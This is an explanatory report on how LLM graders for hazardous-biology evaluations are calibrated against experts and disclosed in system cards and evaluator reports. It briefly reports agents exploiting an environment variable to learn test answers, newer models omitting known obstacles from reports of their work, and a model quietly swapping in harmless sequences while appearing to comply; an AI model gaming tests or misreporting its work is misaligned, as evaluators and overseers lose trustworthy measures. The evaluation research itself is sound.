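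Two experts should read some of the logs independently. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two to four people labelled each of 931 phone-agent logs as a success or failure. Pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time, and they settled disagreements by discussion. Expert errors matter because a correction moves the grader's average towards what the experts would have said, right or wrong. If experts wrongly accepted 3% of failed logs and wrongly rejected 3% of successes, a true success rate of 5.9% would come out as 8.5% even after a perfect correction.

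The sample should cover as many tasks as possible. Runs of the same task often share the same difficulty and the same weakness in the rubric, so a grader that misjudges one will probably misjudge others. For n logs with k from each task, the effective number is roughly:

effective logs = n / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation between logs of the same task)

If that correlation is 0.3, 60 logs spread evenly over 12 tasks give about as much information as 27 independent logs. Taking each log from a different task would avoid this loss, but the spatial benchmark has only 24 tasks, so any sample of more than 24 logs must repeat some of them.

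LongDS-Bench shows how much correlation between answers within a task can widen an interval. GPT-5.4 scored 43.5% on its 2,225 questions. If the answers were independent, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 2 points. Xu and colleagues instead resampled whole tasks and got an interval from 36.1% to 50.9%, as wide as one from about 170 independent answers. An evaluator should also resample whole tasks, not single logs, to calculate the interval for a corrected score.

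For the spatial benchmark, a reasonable spot check might include 60 accepted and 60 rejected logs. Each group would be sampled randomly within tasks, in proportion to how many accepted or rejected logs each task has. Adding 20 targeted logs and a second reading of 30 logs would bring the total to 170 readings. At the earlier guess of one hour per log, that is a little over four weeks of work for one biologist.

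This is enough to correct the overall success rate, but not to compare source models. Arawjo recommends at least 30 expert labels for each system, with a minimum of 15. Labeling 30 logs for each of the spatial benchmark's 11 source models would mean 330 logs and take more than eight weeks. If the grader agrees with every label, Arawjo suggests adding two invented labels for each system, one false pass and one false fail, so that the calculation doesn't treat the grader as perfect.

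### When a calibration expires

An evaluator uses expert labels to estimate a grader's error rates or its average difference from the experts. These estimates are called a calibration. A calibration applies to one combination of source model, grader, rubric and task, and can be wrong if any of them changes.

Adding a new source model requires the most work, because experts have to read its logs. Reusing an old calibration can put the wrong model ahead, as it did in Fiedler's biology test. Fiedler recommends estimating the sum of sensitivity and specificity separately for each model before sharing a calibration between them. But similar values don't prove that sharing is safe. On the maths questions, the differences between the two models' values were small enough to be chance, yet the shared correction still produced a lead that wasn't real.

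When only the grader changes, the expert labels remain valid, so the evaluator can run the new grader on the same logs and calculate its error rates without any new expert work. Skipping this step is risky because a new version of a model can score the same work differently. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how older and newer versions of three open-weight models scored proposals for machine-learning research. The newer Qwen model was more lenient than the older one by about 0.3 standard deviations. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific explanation for each, and 59% of the proposals in its top 30% had not been in the older version's top 30%.

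Subtracting an average difference can correct a grader that has only become more lenient, but it can't restore a changed ranking or distinguish between proposals that all have the same score. Zhang and Yang therefore suggest testing each new version of a grader with about 200 calls on a fixed set of proposals. The evaluator first checks whether the scores still vary, and rejects the new grader if they don't. If the scores vary but the ranking has changed, the evaluator rescores everything. If only the average has moved, the evaluator adjusts it. But the fixed set can exaggerate a change. The newer Gemma model was 0.30 standard deviations stricter on the fixed set but only 0.11 stricter on the main pool, where the difference could be chance.

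Some companies update a model without changing its name, so the grader may change without the evaluator knowing. *Who Drifted* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of items with human labels and having the grader rescore them at intervals. If the scores on this set change, the grader must have changed, because the items and labels are the same. If scores change only on new logs, the agents or tasks are the more likely cause.

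A new rubric can require new expert labels as well as new grader scores. If an evaluator only rewords an instruction, the old labels still apply, but the grader's error rates may change, as Fox and colleagues found with two nearly identical prompts. If the evaluator changes what a criterion means, for example by requiring a comparison by donor where any statistical test used to be enough, experts have to relabel the logs for that criterion.

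A calibration can be wrong for new tasks even if the grader and rubric stay the same, because the grader may no longer agree with people when the cases are different (*PromptOps*, 2026). For example, the Mistral model that gave nearly all research proposals the same score could still tell good from bad in code reviews. A calibration from DNA-ordering logs might likewise be useless for microscopy logs.

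Evaluators who grade continuously can spread the expert work over time. In the system described in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026), people review about 300 items a week, sampled from each of the grader's possible decisions, with extra weight on newer products. If the grader's agreement with the majority falls more than two standard deviations below that of the average human rater, the team revises the grader's instructions and reviews the new version before using it. Experts could hardly read 300 long biology logs a week, but they could relabel a small random sample whenever evaluators add a source model or a group of tasks.

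## What developers and evaluators disclose about their graders

A calibration helps outsiders only if they know which grader, rubric and source model it covers. For tests of hazardous biology, they would usually look for these details in a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model, or in an outside evaluator's report.

### OpenAI's biology tests

OpenAI sorts dangerous biology skills into two levels. A model at the High level could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and a model at the Critical level could help an expert develop a new one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four current tests for each level.

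| Test | What the model submits | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | The statements it considers true | Credit only for exactly the right set |
| Tacit knowledge (60 questions) | One of four options | Comparison with the correct option |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended (108 questions) | A short written answer | Grader not stated |
| TroubleshootingBench (156 questions) | A short written answer | Grader not stated |
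| Four Critical-level tests | Numerical predictions | Comparison with laboratory measurements |

Only two of the eight tests seem to need a human or model grader, and both require only short answers. The Critical-level tests produce logs. In one, the agent has Python, web search and measurements for 5,000 variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy, and it predicts the results for 1,100 others. But the score is a rank correlation between its predictions and the laboratory results, so the log doesn't affect it.

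For the two short-answer tests, the card explains where the questions came from and how well human experts did. Its biology section contains nothing on whether a person or a model graded the answers, what instructions the grader had, or how often it agreed with experts.

Grading errors could affect whether a model reaches OpenAI's threshold on ProtocolQA Open-Ended, which is 54%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. GPT-6 Astra answered 41.4% of the questions correctly, or 45.4% if refusals count as correct. If the grader wrongly rejected 17% of the correct answers and made no other mistakes, the model's real score, with refusals counted as correct, would be about 54%. That false-fail rate is plausible, since the rates for graders in earlier sections ranged from 1% to well above 17%. However, if the same grader also scored the experts with the same false-fail rate, their real score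 would be higher than 54% too, and the model would still be below them.

The other short-answer test, TroubleshootingBench, has the opposite problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4%, above the threshold of 36.4%. A model that deserved exactly 36.4% would also score 48.4% if the grader accepted a quarter of its wrong answers, assuming the model refused as many questions as GPT-6 Astra did. Neither error would have changed the outcome, because OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as High as a precaution. But the tests would matter more for a weaker model close to the High level, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published eight weeks later, still includes both.

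### What OpenAI learned from reading logs

Even when a program computes the score, someone may have to read the logs to find out whether the test works. OpenAI retired a test in which the agent had to pick which of five candidate proteins binds a target. Agents weren't supposed to know how many of the five would bind, but some earlier versions of the model had worked out the number from an environment variable whose name included "single_true". OpenAI found this by analysing the transcripts and couldn't have found it from the final scores alone.

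Another retired test scored DNA sequences that the agent had designed, using specialised biology models that predict how strongly a protein will bind to a sequence. OpenAI concluded that it would become hard to tell whether an agent had become better at biology or was only reproducing the scoring models' mistakes. The same problem arises with language-model graders if developers train agents against them.

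In cybersecurity, OpenAI describes its graders more fully. For ExploitGym, where an agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, a run succeeds only if the agent retrieves a secret code and an agent-based judge confirms that it used the intended flaw. For SEC-bench Pro, OpenAI found that the public grading program couldn't reliably trace an attack to its cause, so OpenAI added a second agent that audits the first agent's log and checks whether repairing the relevant source files stops the attack. Biology evaluators could copy both designs, which combine an endpoint check with a model grader that looks for shortcuts. The descriptions don't include error rates for either judge.

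### GPT-6.2 and the simulated laboratory

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. The company again rated its new models High for biology and added several exploratory tests that Turner (2026) quotes at length in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*.

The disclosure most relevant to long logs comes from Sequitur Research, which tested how much of a laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out in a simulation. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and plan how to validate its first findings. This involved designing the experiment, operating instruments, handling samples, recovering from mistakes and interpreting data, with no human guidance once a run had started. The project would take several weeks in a real laboratory. OpenAI hasn't set a threshold for a worrying result.

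The passages Turner quotes from OpenAI's card don't explain how Sequitur scored the runs, but they have gaps, so the full card may explain it. A simulation should make part of the scoring easy, because its software can record what is in each tube and which commands the agent sent. A program could then check whether the agent mixed the right samples. Checking whether the agent chose a sensible experiment or drew the right conclusion from ambiguous data is harder, and would probably require an expert or a model grader.

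A second new test, EUREKA-Bench, separates these two kinds of scoring. The model develops a new computational method, and the card, as Turner quotes it, describes one score for how accurately the method predicts unseen results and another for how novel it is. An endpoint check is suitable for accuracy, but novelty takes judgement, so readers would need to know who or what judged it.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. The finding comes from alignment tests, not biology tests. But if an agent does the same in biology, a grader that sees only its final report can't identify what the agent left out.

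### Outside evaluators

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tests some models before their release. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access to the model on October 26, sent OpenAI its first findings four days later, and delivered its final report on November 13. The assessment combined knowledge tests, two agent tests, a test of refusals, and manual questioning by SecureBio's virologists. SecureBio follows the same principles in all its assessments and bases them on AEF-1, a transparency standard for independent evaluators.

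At least two of SecureBio's tests don't need a model grader. In its Virology Capabilities Test, the same set of 322 questions that OpenAI uses, a model gets credit only for selecting the exact set of true statements. In ReproBAIT, an agent rebuilds a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers, and the score is the rebuilt tool's performance as a percentage of the original's. GPT-6.2 Astra scored between 78% and 107%, depending on the task.

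Another test measures whether an agent can get DNA sequences past DNA suppliers' safety screening. In SecureBio's earlier assessment of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI summarises in that model's card, one response was the first to receive full credit on both scoring criteria. SecureBio's experts then reviewed it and raised concerns about efficiency and reliability, which left it unclear whether the approach would work in practice. Without their review, readers might have taken the full score as proof that it would.

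Manual reading also helps to interpret refusals. On the same test, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests when OpenAI's separate safety filters were off. But SecureBio found that the model had sometimes replaced the hazardous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. A count of refusals alone would not have distinguished these runs from others in which the model complied. After SecureBio reported the low refusal rate, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request.

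Scores can be hard to compare even without a model grader. The card gives three results for GPT-6 Astra on the virology test. OpenAI measured 55.8% when it counted refusals as wrong and 63.1% when it counted them as correct, while SecureBio excluded refusals and measured 57.8% on a pre-release version. An evaluator who publishes only one such score should explain how they treated refusals.

Graders can also refuse to score answers. *LABBench2*, a page of benchmark results from the UK AI Security Institute, identifies Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader of GPT-5.2's answers in four categories of biology questions. It also lists the categories that a program scored and explains that answers the grader refused to score don't count as wrong. In one category, refusals left 9 of 168 answers unscored. Counting all nine as correct instead of wrong would raise the result by 5.4 points. The institute disclosed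 all this in a few lines. On hazardous biology, a grader may refuse more often, and the answers it refuses to score may be the most dangerous ones.

Outside evaluators may also see less of the log than the developer does. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, the user-facing API didn't consistently provide summaries of the model's reasoning. According to OpenAI, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. Without these summaries, an expert or model grader who relied on them would have to judge the agent mostly by its actions.

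### Long-form tasks at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute has published one of the most detailed descriptions of a model grader for biology. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink asked models from late 2024 for step-by-step laboratory instructions that would take an expert several hours to write. The models produced long written answers, not agent logs, although some could search the web first. The published example is a harmless task, engineering a petunia to resist a pesticide without letting the change spread through pollen.

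The grader gives each answer two scores. For the first, experts write a scale from 0 to 10, where each level includes all the requirements of the levels below. The grader starts at the bottom and stops at the first requirement the answer fails. An answer needs at least 5 to count as feasible, because anything lower lacks something essential. The second score is the sum of points for every requirement the answer meets, regardless of order.

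An ordinary total can hide a fatal mistake, such as a missed label swap, and the two scores address this weakness. On the ladder, a fatal mistake at level 3 limits the score to 2, however good the rest of the answer is. The points then show whether the rest was nearly complete or poor. Biology logs could be scored the same way if experts can agree on which steps are essential.

The grader scores each answer ten times, and the institute reports the median. This removes occasional errors but not those that the grader makes every time. To find those, the institute randomly picks five answers per task that the grader rated feasible and has two experts grade them.

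On the petunia task, the experts lowered the scores of more than 70% of the answers they checked. A common reason was that the rubric required the answer to name the vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant, and the grader accepted a generic one. The experts followed the rubric closely rather than using their own judgement, so these were grading errors. Pencharz and colleagues also ask whether naming the vector makes the plan more likely to succeed, and if it doesn't, the requirement should be removed.

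The effect on the headline result could be large. The grader rated 86% of the answers from OpenAI's o1-preview as feasible. If experts had downgraded 70% of those, and every downgraded answer had fallen below 5, only 26% would have remained feasible. The true figure is probably higher, because an answer can drop from 8 to 6 and still be feasible. The sample was also small, at five answers per task.

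Checking only the answers that the grader accepted doesn't show how many good answers it rejected. In a safety test, wrongly rejecting good answers may be the more serious error, because it makes a dangerous model look harmless. Pencharz and colleagues acknowledge that the grader will give a low score to a valid approach that isn't in the rubric. They report that the grader's scores correlated strongly with expert grades after several rounds of revising the rubric and the instructions, but little of that work carries over to a new task.

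### Program checks in ABC-Bench

Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) try to avoid these difficulties in *ABC-Bench* by choosing tasks that a program can score. The benchmark, built mainly by SecureBio, has three biology tasks for agents. They prefer benchmarks that use a program to check the files an agent produces, because grading by people or models is more subjective. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used the tasks in their model reports.

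In one task, the agent writes code for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. A program tests whether the code runs in a simulator and whether the volumes, reagents and incubation are correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got perfect scores in all ten attempts, while biologists with programming experience averaged 0.20 out of 1.

Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real laboratory. An older model, o4-mini-high, wrote the code, and a person passed any error messages back to it until the code compiled. All three experiments produced the right DNA, which sequencing confirmed. The success rate was higher than in the simulation, probably because agents there didn't always test their own code. The simulated check therefore underestimated what the model could achieve with a little help, even though it may have scored every submission correctly.

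Few evaluators can check whether work that a grader passes also succeeds in the lab, and this check works only for tasks with a clear physical result. Some biology tests will still need model graders, because a program can't easily determine whether an agent interpreted conflicting evidence sensibly.

### The STREAM reporting standard

STREAM is a checklist for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological skills. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. When a model grades the answers, a report should explain:

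- which base model did the grading and how the evaluator modified it
- how the grading worked
- whether the evaluator compared the grader with human graders or other model graders.

For human graders, STREAM calls for details of who they were, how they graded and how often they agreed. It also covers matters that affect both human and model grading, such as the number of questions and how experts wrote and checked the grading criteria.

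The table applies the three questions about model graders to the short-answer tests in the GPT-6 Astra card and to the UK institute's long-form tasks. The institute's document is a useful comparison, even though it isn't a system card, because its evaluators set out to explain their method.

| STREAM question | OpenAI's short-answer tests | Pencharz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Which model graded? | Missing | Missing, though the institute can use graders from several families |
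| How did grading work? | Missing, including whether a person or a model graded | Stated: a 0–10 ladder, separate points and the median of ten runs |
| How did the grader compare with others? | Missing | Stated: experts downgraded more than 70% of the sampled answers |

OpenAI does better on other parts of the checklist. For both tests, it reports the number of questions, the number of experts who took the test and their 80th-percentile score. It also reports that independent experts reviewed the TroubleshootingBench questions.

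*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) also includes Anthropic and Google in its comparison of STREAM scores. For each test, it counts how many of the applicable criteria a report met at least partly. OpenAI's o3 report met 11 of 20 for ProtocolQA and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions. The report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the one on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. Most of the criteria don't concern grading. The reports are also old by now, so the figures may not describe the companies' current practice.

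STREAM's third question is too easy to satisfy. The summary checklist allows a grader to be compared with another model grader instead of with people. But on LatchBio's spatial benchmark, the model graders agreed far more closely with each other than with the endpoint check. A report can also satisfy the checklist without separating false passes from false fails, although they have opposite effects in a safety test.

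### How much can evaluators publish?

Evaluators have good reasons to keep some details private. A rubric for a hazardous task may list the most important steps and the mistakes that would make an attempt fail, which could help someone with harmful intentions. Publishing a test can also spoil it, because later models may learn the answers in training. To avoid this, OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench from laboratory procedures that aren't available online.

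These reasons apply much less to information about the grader. RAND, for instance, withheld its DNA-ordering tasks and rubric but still published the error of every grader it tested. To take an invented example, an evaluator could report that Claude Sonnet 5 graded 156 answers once each, and that two virologists regraded 60 of the answers it accepted and 60 it rejected, without seeing its verdicts. The virologists found 7 false passes and 4 false fails, and agreed with each other on 91% of the answers. Such figures contain no dangerous information, but they would let readers estimate how far the score might be off.

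Evaluators can still reasonably withhold some details. Agreement figures for each criterion might reveal the criteria, so evaluators may have to publish only overall figures. Naming the grader could also make it easier for a developer to tune its model to produce output that the grader scores highly, so a worried evaluator could withhold the name until it stops using the test.

For details that really are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer show them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in the report. The statement would be most useful if it specified what the third party checked. Reading a rubric is much less work than regrading a sample of answers, but only regrading can show how often the grader is wrong.

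OpenAI already publishes some conclusions without the details behind them. In a secure setting, it had two experts in pandemic science try to get dangerous new ideas from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that had no biological safeguards. It kept the findings secret but published the experts' overall verdict, quoted by Turner, that the model was weak at open-ended thinking about biological threats. A summary of how well a grader agreed with experts would reveal even less.

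The shortage of experts is a stronger objection, especially shortly before a release. SecureBio had 18 days between first access and its final report. The spot check from the previous section would take one biologist more than four weeks, and for hazardous tasks, whoever reads the logs may need specialist knowledge and permission to see the material. Evaluators could do much of the work earlier, on logs from older models, and have experts label only a smaller sample from the new model.

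Developers may validate a grader without reporting it. OpenAI, for example, may have compared its grader for the short-answer tests with experts and left the result out of the card. Disclosure also doesn't make a grader accurate. STREAM rates the quality of reporting, not the quality of the test, and the UK institute disclosed an expert check that had a poor result.

Evaluators have an incentive to withhold a bad agreement figure, because publishing it invites criticism that they may otherwise escape. Readers can counter this by treating an undisclosed error rate as unknown rather than zero, and by calculating how large an error would change the conclusion, as for ProtocolQA above.
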